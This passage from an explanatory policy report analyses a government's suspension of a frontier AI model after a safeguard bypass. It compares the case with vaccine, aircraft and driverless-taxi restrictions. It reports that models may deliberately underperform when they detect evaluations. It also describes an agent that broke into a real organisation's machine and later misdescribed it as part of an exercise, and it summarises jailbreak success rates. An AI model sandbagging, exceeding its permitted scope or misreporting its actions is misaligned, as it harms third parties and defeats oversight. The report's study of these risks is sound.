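The technique that led to the June suspension would probably rate CJS-0, based on Anthropic's own tests. The rule behind that rating is reasonable, since an attacker gains nothing from a bypass that produces what free tools already offer. The rule is also very convenient for Anthropic, whose main defence in June was that weaker models could do the same. And it can hide a weakness in the classifier, if a technique that yields only routine help today would yield something worse from a more capable model behind the same classifier.

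In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores a jailbreak from zero to three on nearly the same four criteria and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again counts most, and a three means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's.

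The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the framework covers only cybersecurity safeguards, so it would not rate a bypass that helped someone make a pathogen.

An agreed severity scale would help researchers who report bypasses, even if governments never used it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to such reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for repairs, and do not promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of these developers before release.

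### What tests in 2025 and 2026 found, and what they missed

The same safeguard can pass one test and fail another. In February 2025 Anthropic described an early version of its classifiers. According to Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak. In separate tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, a large improvement that still let 44 in every thousand attempts succeed. A reviewer who checked only for universal jailbreaks would have reported that the classifiers passed.

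Two outside tests of Fable 5 had different results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. But *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that automated attacks on Fable 5 produced a harmful answer in 2.72 percent of 15,652 attempts.

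The results are compatible because FAR.AI looked for reliable help with the most serious misuse, while Franco counted individual harmful answers in ten categories, including misinformation and copyright infringement. Franco's figure is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, but it shows that a model can still give harmful answers after passing its reviews.

Later models have similar rates for more serious subjects. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In reports from November 2026, the rate was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 51 percent against Astra and 95 percent against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figures could be lower if a few questions account for most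 of the successes, or higher if attackers learn as they go. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

In tests of what a model can do, a low score may only mean that the testers stopped too early. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, on a simulated attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, its performance was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An attacker who could pay for more tokens could presumably do better. But the simulated network had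 no active defenders, so the result may overstate what the model could do to a well-protected company.

The model failed another of the institute's simulations, an attack on the control systems of an industrial plant. It got stuck in the plant's ordinary computer network and never reached the control systems. The failure therefore does not show that the model is incapable of industrial sabotage, which the institute had not yet tested.

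All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it will in use. Kaur points out that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. If a model refuses dangerous requests because it has recognised a test, 3,000 refusals may all follow from that recognition and so provide no more evidence than one. The problem is less serious for a separate classifier than for the model's own refusals or a test of its abilities.

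Models can also mistake reality for a test. In January 2026, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a hacking exercise that was mistakenly connected to the internet, and it broke into a real organisation's machine. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that only 1 percent of the model's recorded reasoning raised the possibility that the machine belonged to an outsider. Whenever Anthropic questioned the model later, it described the machine as part of the exercise. Anthropic disclosed the attack in September, about eight months after it happened. Reviewers can therefore miss a failure that has already occurred in their own tests.

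### How a cleared model changes

Reviewers examine one version of a model, with particular safeguards and tools. Customers may later connect it to a code repository or a company network, and users find better ways to instruct it. They can also let it work for longer than the testers did, which the British results suggest would raise its performance. The model can then do things that nobody saw in the review, even though its weights haven't changed.

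The developer can also change a model's safeguards after it passes a test. Anthropic says that its classifiers may change as it gets feedback, and that it intends to keep blocking high-risk security work until it can better limit access to trusted users. This implies that it may eventually allow some of that work. It is also trying to reduce the number of harmless requests that the new classifier blocks. Each change could be sensible, but with a smaller safety margin, some bypasses would reach dangerous behaviour that they could not reach before. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report on safeguards that their effectiveness may shift over time, and promised to keep monitoring whether its findings still held.

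A newer version of a model may be less safe than the one reviewers cleared. Franco measured a harmful answer rate of 8.19 percent for Fable 5.1, three times that of Fable 5. Part of the difference may be due to Franco switching to a newer attacking system between the two rounds. Even so, it would be rash to assume that Fable 5's clearance also applies to Fable 5.1.

### Which findings should reopen a clearance

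Reopening a clearance means testing the model again, which does not require suspending the model in the meantime. Whether a finding justifies even a retest depends on what the reviewers knew when they cleared the model.

| Finding after the review | Should reviewers have expected it? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A bypass that reaches only the safety margin | Yes | Repair it |
| A narrow bypass to help that weaker models also give | Yes | Repair it |
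| A narrow bypass that gives experts new dangerous help | As a possibility | Retest that ability |
| A universal jailbreak | As a possibility | Reopen the clearance |
| More successes than the tests allowed for | No | Reopen the clearance |
| A new dangerous ability, from better tools or longer runs | As a possibility | Retest that ability |
| Signs that the model recognised the tests | As a possibility | Repeat the affected tests |

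If reviewers cleared Fable 5 partly because thousands of hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak, the discovery of one removes part of the reason for the clearance. The row on universal jailbreaks may still look unfair to developers, since Anthropic said at launch that somebody would probably find one eventually, but reviewers can foresee a finding without having accepted its consequences. After such a discovery, the developer's best argument for keeping the model available would be that its monitoring can catch misuse and that it can fix the vulnerability quickly.

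The number of successes provides a fairly objective trigger. If reviewers made 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeded, they have allowed for a success rate of up to 0.1 percent. If the developer's records later show 400 successes in a million similar attempts (0.04 percent), the review was not wrong, although 400 might still be too many if the harm is grave enough. If the records show 5,000 (0.5 percent), the reviewers either had bad luck or tested the wrong things, and they need to find out which.

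By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique belongs in the first two rows, but officials may have thought that the working exploit put it in the third. Testers could settle this by giving weaker models the same task, as Anthropic says it did, and government testers could repeat the comparison without relying on the company. The dispute would have been easier to resolve if the original reviewers had written down which bypasses they expected and which would change their minds. Officials could then have compared Amazon's report with that list on June 11, before asking Anthropic to withdraw anything.

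## What happened when other approved technologies were restricted

Drug regulators have decades of records of findings that led them to reopen an approval, and regulators of aircraft and driverless cars have some too. These records are the main evidence on the second point of dispute between the four positions, which is how often a restriction after approval turns out to be right, and how much harm results from imposing a needless restriction or failing to impose a needed one.

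### How often approval misses a danger

Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010, and published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 2017. According to PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, they defined a "safety event" as a withdrawal by the FDA or the maker over safety concerns, a boxed warning added by the FDA (the most prominent kind on an American label), or an FDA safety communication about a risk. Over a median of 11.7 years, they found 123 events, only three of them withdrawals. The events affected 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent.

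These risks were discovered later mainly because the trials were small. According to The Hospitalist, most of the trials behind an FDA approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Downing told Pharmacy Times that the risks emerged four years after approval on average. Safety events were more frequent among psychiatric drugs, biologics (medicines made from living cells) and drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on earlier and more limited evidence.

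Withdrawal was also rare in studies of other groups of drugs. The figures in the table come from Downing and colleagues, *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications*, *How safe are new drugs?* and *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*.

| Drugs | Any later safety action | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 222 new drugs, United States, 2001–2010 | 71 (32%) | 3 (1.4%) |
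| 185 new medicines, European Union, 2001–2010 | 53 (29%) | 5 (2.7%) |
| 528 new drugs, Canada, 1990–2009 | Not counted | 22 (4.2%), 19 of them for safety |
| 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, United States, 2011–2020 | 36 (69%) | 2 (3.8%) |

The middle column mixes different definitions of a safety action. The cancer study counted every new entry in the label's ordinary list of warnings. Without those entries, at most 12 of its 52 drugs (23 percent) had a safety action.

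A drug that regulators take off the market may come back. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* describes ponatinib, a leukaemia drug whose sale stopped in 2013 because it could cause life-threatening blood clots. It returned after two months because the benefits for its small group of patients seemed to outweigh the risks.

These studies give some support to both the second and the third position. Reviewers often missed a danger that deserved a warning, but they rarely approved a drug that had to be withdrawn. The studies cannot show how often the later restriction was right. If the FDA warned about an injury that a drug does not cause, Downing and colleagues would still have counted the warning as a safety event.

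In Europe, whether a medicine received a warning or was withdrawn also depended heavily on the regulator. France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom oversaw the same medicines under the same European approvals. The French regulator issued a warning or withdrawal for 50 of the 53 medicines, and the Spanish regulator for only 21. All four regulators acted on just 17. Either the French regulator warned about some minor risks or the Spanish regulator failed to warn about some important ones, but we can't tell which from the counts alone.

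### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, 45 days after the FDA had authorised it for emergency use. Six women had developed a very unusual combination of clots in the veins that drain the brain and a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help blood to clot. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) gives the official record of the next ten days.

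The pause first led to the discovery of more cases. By April 21, physicians at the two agencies had confirmed 15 among about 7.98 million doses. Thirteen were in women aged 18 to 49, a rate of 7 per million doses in that group, and three of the 15 patients had died. The vaccine's main trial had included one such case, in a man, which nobody could have distinguished from chance. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 7 per million would have required a trial of about 430,000 women of that age with no cases.

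The CDC's advisory committee then compared the clots with the illness the vaccine would prevent. In its model, the committee assumed that vaccination with this product would resume at half the earlier rate and that the other two American vaccines would stay in use. The ranges depend on how fast the virus was spreading.

| Choice for the next six months | COVID-19 deaths prevented | Clotting cases expected |
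|---|---|---|
| Resume for all adults | 586 to 1,435 | 26 |
| Resume only for people aged 50 and over | 54 to 257 | 2 |

Limiting the vaccine to older people would have prevented 24 clotting cases but caused at least 500 more deaths from COVID-19. On April 23 the committee voted 10 to 4 to resume use for all adults, and the FDA added a warning about clots. The four dissenters wanted a stronger warning for younger women, not a longer pause.

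The same model allows a crude estimate of the harm done by the ten-day pause. If the benefits were spread evenly over six months, ten days of vaccination at the full earlier rate would prevent roughly 60 to 160 deaths and cause about three clotting cases. The pause probably led to far fewer deaths than that, since many people who missed a dose could get another brand that week or this one later. But it did some harm, plausibly more than the pause itself averted. The better argument for the pause is that it informed people. Doctors ordinarily treat clots with heparin, which patients with this syndrome should not receive, and the agencies warned them of this in an alert on April 13. The agencies could have sent that alert without a pause, though fewer doctors might have read it.

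Critics at the time were more worried that the pause would frighten people away from vaccines in general. It certainly made people less willing to take this one. The share willing to take it fell from 49 percent to 19 percent within a week, according to polling that MacNeil and colleagues cite. It is harder to tell whether the pause also put people off other vaccines, because vaccination was slowing in April 2021 anyway as fewer willing people were left to vaccinate.

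Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, surveyed American internet users before, during and after the pause. Among the unvaccinated, the share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Much of the rise during the pause may have occurred because willing people got vaccinated and so left the unvaccinated group. That group shrank from 68 percent of respondents before the pause to 64 percent during it, while the hesitant share of it rose from about 62 to 67 percent. If 42 of every 100 respondents were hesitant throughout, that share would have risen from 62 to 66 percent without anybody changing their mind.

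One worrying exception was that hesitancy among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents had been falling before the pause and rose during it. The surveys also relied on the 5 or 7 percent of people who agreed to take part.

Other American evidence on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause conflicts. *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause*, a report from the COVID States Project, which surveys Americans about the pandemic, found no evidence that the pause affected people's intentions to get vaccinated. *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* used weekly vaccinations instead of surveys to estimate how the rollout would have gone without the pause, and concluded that the pause led to a significant decrease in vaccinations. Actual vaccinations are better evidence than stated intentions, but the result depends on that estimate being right. PolitiFact found that polls were also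 split, with one showing more enthusiasm for vaccination after the pause and another showing rising concern about side effects.

Europe offers a better test, because only some countries suspended the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine over similar clots in March 2021. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared the change in uptake in 19 countries that paused the vaccine with the change in nine that did not, to remove the effect of lasting differences between the countries. After the pause, uptake of a first dose of any vaccine was about half a percentage point lower in the countries that had paused, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

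That is reassuring only about short pauses, because Jain and Lorgelly left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine. News of the pauses also crossed borders and may have reduced confidence in the nine other countries too, which would hide an effect.

How officials describe a danger seems to matter as much as whether they pause use of the product. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, Mishra and Dexter showed 557 unvaccinated Americans official web pages that mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots. When asked how many reports there were, 58 percent guessed 100 or more, but the actual number was six.

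In December 2021 the committee changed its advice and recommended the other vaccines available in the United States over Johnson & Johnson's, as Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022) record in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*. The FDA narrowed the vaccine's authorisation in May 2022. By then there were more confirmed cases of the clotting disorder and plenty of the alternative vaccines, so the officials who resumed vaccination in April 2021 and those who advised against the product in December could both have been right.

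### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest recent case of a regulator waiting too long to restrict a technology it had approved. On October 29, 2018, a new 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A single faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the aircraft was about to stall, causing automatic flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. In November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the design, ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recognise and counter the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

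In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a permanent fix, the Boeing 737 MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every three years. A congressional committee published the estimate a year later. At that average rate, the chance of another crash in the next four and a half months would be about one in eight, but the actual estimated risk was lower because few of the aircraft were yet in service. The agency seems to have expected the new software to arrive before another crash.

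The second crash, in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union did so the day after that. On March 12 the FAA said it had found no basis for a grounding. Wreckage and satellite tracking then showed similarities between the two flights, and the FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, hours after Canada did. By then most of the world's major aviation regulators had acted.

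The first regulators to ground the plane had less evidence about the second crash than the FAA did, but they drew the better conclusion. The FAA defended its delay by saying that it followed data and the others did not. This was partly right, because China acted before anyone had read the flight recorders. But two crashes of a nearly new aircraft type within five months were also data, and the FAA already had its own estimate of the risk.

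The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how far the software could push the nose down. Airlines also had to modify each aircraft and retrain pilots in simulators. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion.

Waiting after the first crash did not save that money. The flaw was real, so the aircraft would have been grounded eventually. The delay of four and a half months brought in a little revenue, and 157 people died in the second crash. Officials deciding whether to suspend a product often weigh the full cost of a suspension against the danger, but if the fault will probably force a suspension anyway, waiting saves much less than that.

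It may also matter that the FAA was judging its own work, since it had cleared the design and let Boeing employees do part of the certification on its behalf. The Chinese and European regulators had less to defend. The officials who restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 had apparently taken no part in testing it, so they were not judging their own work, but they also lacked the testers' knowledge.

### Cruise's driverless taxis

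On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted to let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eleven weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which also regulated driverless taxis, suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver.

A single accident triggered the restriction. On October 2 a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but hit her. The taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was designed to pull over after such an impact, so the taxi moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

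One accident is little evidence of a car's overall safety, and a human driver had caused the first impact. But every Cruise taxi ran the same software, and the recording showed exactly what it did. The department could act without knowing the injury rate if it believed that any Cruise car would do the same thing in the same situation. Cruise effectively conceded this in November, when it recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

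The department's second reason was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the company had shown them video of the impact but not of the dragging. Cruise said it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The meeting did Cruise more harm than the accident, because a regulator that depends on a company's records can tolerate a known fault for a while, but not the suspicion of undisclosed ones.

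The suspension had no end date, but the department told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. Cruise never resumed driverless rides in California, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Cruise was already losing a great deal of money before the suspension, so it is hard to know how much the suspension contributed to this outcome. The order did not apply to Waymo, which went on to expand, so the public kept most of the benefit of driverless taxis even after Cruise's taxi business ended.

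### The count of false alarms

The danger was real in all three of these cases, but this does not show that it usually is, because cases become famous when somebody is hurt.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated a risk that did not exist, and accepted four as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if authorities had taken mandatory measures against a suspected risk and later science gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose it (Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*).

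Most of the 88 cases failed one of these tests. In about a third, the evidence indicated a real risk, and in another third the science was unsettled. In the rest, authorities had taken no action, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the complaint was about a side effect of the remedy.

The four false alarms were an odd collection:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did not return.
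- In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that officials wrongly believed caused cancer in people.
- The FDA was slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

The study has only one clear example that bears on whether governments wrongly pull cleared products. The saccharin label restricted a product that was already on sale, but a label is the mildest kind of restriction. The corn and flu programmes were not restrictions, and the delay over irradiation came before approval.

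Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, because they are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. Their study is too limited to support that conclusion. The 88 cases came from a list of complaints, drawn mostly from a few authors, rather than a sample of all precautionary rules, so four false alarms in 88 cases is not an error rate. If every unsettled case also turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from four to about 33.

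Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of testing the record but objected that Hansen and colleagues used questionable criteria, which labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". Their classification of acid rain shows a problem with such labels. Critics had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. In 1996, a federal research programme found that most forest ecosystems were not known to suffer from it, but that some sensitive ones, such as high-altitude spruce and fir forests, did. Hansen and Tickner classified it as a real risk, which is accurate, but a critic could still think the response was greater than the danger warranted.

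The definition of a false alarm excludes real risks that officials exaggerated, though exaggeration is what developers are most likely to complain about. Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, so the June suspension could hardly count as a false alarm under this definition, even if the bypass was as trivial as Anthropic says.

The individual histories are the more useful parts of the study. In the late 1970s, American officials learned that nitrites, which preserve bacon, could form cancer-causing compounds, but they also knew that nitrites prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. Instead of banning nitrites, the Department of Agriculture ordered lower doses, required an additive that blocks the harmful reaction, and helped producers who fell short. Within a year of the department starting its monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free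 of confirmable levels of the compounds. These conditions of use seem to have achieved what a recall would have, at a fraction of the cost, though critics still cite the case as a scare.

The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme is a contrasting case. In January of that year, a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Officials had some theories about how often pandemics recur, and all of them suggested a bad winter. One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, which would have let officials decide later whether to vaccinate. His colleagues barely discussed this, partly because they feared that distribution would take too long. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated before the programme ended. The vaccine led to some deaths, and the epidemic never arrived.

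### Winter deaths after Fukushima

A restriction can also do serious harm even when it responds to a real danger. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Over about the next year, Japan's other reactors, which regulators had cleared, shut down, and utilities burned more imported fossil fuel to replace their power.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that the costlier fuel raised electricity prices. Households responded by using less electricity, and more people died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. The paper treats the price rise as a natural experiment because households did not choose it and the accident that caused it had nothing to do with how cold the winter was. If deaths on freezing days rose after prices did, by more than the weather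 alone would predict, the price rise is a plausible cause.

The 2019 paper estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself. The journal version, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), kept the finding about cold weather but dropped the comparison from its abstract. That was wise, because the result depends heavily on whether one counts deaths from the evacuation. Radiation from the accident has killed very few people so far, if any, so almost any rise in winter deaths would exceed the radiation deaths. The evacuation killed many more, mostly old and sick people.

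The comparison is also the wrong one for judging the closure, because the accident had already happened when the other reactors were closed. The benefit of closing them was a lower chance of a second accident. Judging the closure would require comparing the winter deaths with that reduction in risk multiplied by the harm a second accident would cause, and the study does not estimate either the reduction or the harm.

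The first half of the argument is also open to doubt. After the disaster the Japanese government urged people to save electricity, and some would have turned down their heating out of duty whatever the price. Even if the price was to blame, the closure harmed people only because nobody protected them from the higher price. A subsidy for heating old people's homes might have prevented many of the deaths without restarting the reactors. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out illness caused by smoke from burning extra fossil fuel, and including it would make the closure look worse.

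None of this makes the basic finding unlikely, and the finding bears directly on the third position. Defenders of a reviewed model say that withdrawing it causes harm that nobody sees. In Japan, nobody could have named a person whom the closure killed, and economists needed years of mortality records to find the deaths. Hansen and Tickner argue that the American halt in building reactors was not an example of a false alarm, citing accidents, waste and construction costs. Those reasons address whether the danger was real, but not whether the alternative was worse.

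### Evidence, reversal, substitutes and return

Set side by side, the three suspensions differ from one another at least as much as they differ from the suspension of Fable 5.

| | Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Boeing 737 MAX | Cruise | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Six cases of clots | Second fatal crash | One injury, on video | A bypass that researchers demonstrated |
| Time from trigger to restriction | Not recorded here, but 45 days after authorisation | 3 days; 19 weeks after the first crash | 22 days | 1 day after Amazon's call |
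| Length | 10 days | 20 months | Never lifted in practice | 19 days |
| Substitutes | Two other vaccines | Older aircraft | Waymo and human drivers | Opus 4.8 and rival models |
| Condition for return | Review of cases in public meetings | Published list of changes | Steps given to the company | None published |

The vaccine pause could be short because evidence arrived quickly. Symptoms began about eight days after the injection, doctors across the country knew what to report, and millions of people had already had the dose. The number of known cases more than doubled within ten days. The 737 MAX needed an engineering repair as well as an explanation, so more reports could not have returned it to service in ten days. A suspended model might resemble either case, because testing whether weaker models can do what a jailbroken model did takes days, while building safeguards that withstand a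 whole class of attacks may take months.

In every case, the order was easy to reverse but its effects were hard to undo. The vaccine was back in clinics within days, but its reputation never recovered. Cruise lost its business while it was still formally allowed to reapply. A hosted model can be restored faster than any of these products, and Fable 5's users seem to have had little reason to fear it afterwards, since the danger was to other people.

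Restrictions did less harm when people had good substitutes. An American who wanted a vaccine in April 2021 could usually get a different one, and a passenger could fly on an older 737. Japan's substitute for nuclear power was expensive, and Neidell and colleagues think the expense killed people. By this standard, the June suspension mainly hurt people who needed what only the newer model could do, since others could do the same work with Opus 4.8.

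The Fable 5 order compares worst on its conditions for return. The committee that reviewed the vaccine met in public, published its model and recorded its votes, including the reasons of the four members who were outvoted. The FAA published a draft of its conditions for the 737 MAX and took comments on it. Even the California department, whose order was the most open-ended of the three, told Cruise what it had to do. All three regulators did this while the danger was still under investigation.

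### Where the comparison with AI fails

These regulators could count injuries. The CDC divided 15 cases by 7.98 million doses to get a rate it could compare with deaths from COVID-19. Officials in June 2026 had a demonstration and a reported suspicion of misuse, but no confirmed victim. Only Anthropic knew how many people had used Fable 5, and for what. Without a rate, an official cannot make the vaccine committee's comparison and must instead judge how much help the bypass gave.

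Such a count would be hard to build even if everyone cooperated. A doctor who sees an unusual clot can ask which vaccine the patient had, and crash investigators know which aircraft crashed. But a hospital hit by ransomware usually cannot tell whether an AI model helped the attackers, let alone which model. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity to the government would cover only the misuse that the company detects.

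Cruise is the closest of the three cases to restricting an AI model over a jailbreak, because its regulator also treated one failure as evidence about every copy of the software. But the pedestrian was not trying to make the car fail, and nobody could use the department's description of the fault to injure people. People can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes the flaw, so officials have a reason to keep the method secret that the CDC did not have.

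The size of the worst case differs too. A flawed airliner kills a few hundred people at a time, and the first crash makes the danger public. The record of drugs, aircraft and taxis contains no warnings of a catastrophe on the scale of an engineered pandemic, so we can't use it to estimate how often such warnings are correct. Even a high rate of false alarms would not settle whether to act on them. By the break-even test, a $200 million suspension that could avert a loss of $10 billion would be worth imposing even if 19 such warnings in 20 were false.

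The closest precedent for that kind of decision may be the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, although it did not restrict anything. Officials then also had a handful of cases, some plausible theory and the memory of a disaster. They responded by vaccinating 40 million people, which could not be undone.

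## Whether holding back one model lowers the risk

Officials can easily reverse the suspension of a hosted model, but the suspension may still achieve nothing. It lowers the risk only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere, or if someone makes use of the delay.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to the risk from other tools people already have. Suppose attackers would cause $10 billion of damage with a jailbroken model and could cause $8 billion with other tools. The marginal risk is $2 billion, which is the most that withdrawing the model could prevent. The share *r* of the risk that a restriction removes in the break-even formula is therefore at most 0.2. A restriction that costs $200 million is then worth having only if the probability of the $10 billion loss is above 10 percent, compared with 2 percent if attackers had no substitute.

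Someone denied access to the model could turn to alternatives, including open-weight models, rival hosted models with weak safeguards, and hired experts. An alternative is a full substitute only if it is about as cheap and reliable. If the alternative is a weaker model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, releasing the stronger model would still add most of the risk it would add if the weaker one didn't exist.

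### Anthropic's tests on other models

After the June order, Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including eight it names, also reproduced the one exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is the most important because it is an open-weight model, which no government can withdraw. If Anthropic is right, the reported technique added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed.

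Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large stake in the results. Its account does not give the prompts or the number of attempts, so it does not show whether the testers gave the weaker models only the code in which Fable 5 had already found flaws. That would have made the flaws much easier to find.

Outside tests make part of the claim plausible. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tested how well models find a common flaw in which an application fails to check whether a user may see a record. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, while the best Claude model in the test scored 37 percent. But Drew Dennison, Semgrep's chief technology officer, said no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into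 a working exploit.

Scores on ExploitBench, which tests exploit development, support his claim. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites these figures, which come mainly from CAISI.

| Model | Who could use it in mid-June 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | The public | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public | 38.1 |
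| GLM-5.2 | Anyone who downloaded it | 21.4 |

Anthropic's result is therefore a fair reason to think that the reported bypass did little harm, but it does not show what a universal jailbreak would make possible. The other models matched Fable 5 only on the tasks in Amazon's report. Someone with a universal jailbreak could give Fable 5 much harder tasks, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model, exploits flaws more effectively than any other model.

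An official could accept all of Anthropic's tests and still worry that somebody might extend Amazon's technique into a universal jailbreak. If there were a 1 percent chance of that, and the jailbreak would add $10 billion of damage, the expected marginal harm would be $100 million, even though the technique itself added no harm.

Developers also can't always count on other models being able to do the same. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, that the network had no human defenders, and that a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended.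 Even so, a new model can evidently do things that its predecessor of a few months earlier cannot.

### How far open models trail

Holding back a model no longer protects anybody once an open-weight model is as capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

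AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, compares the hacking ability of open and closed models. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

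Two other estimates are similar. The research firm Lyptus put the lag in hacking ability at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity, published in October, was six to seven months.

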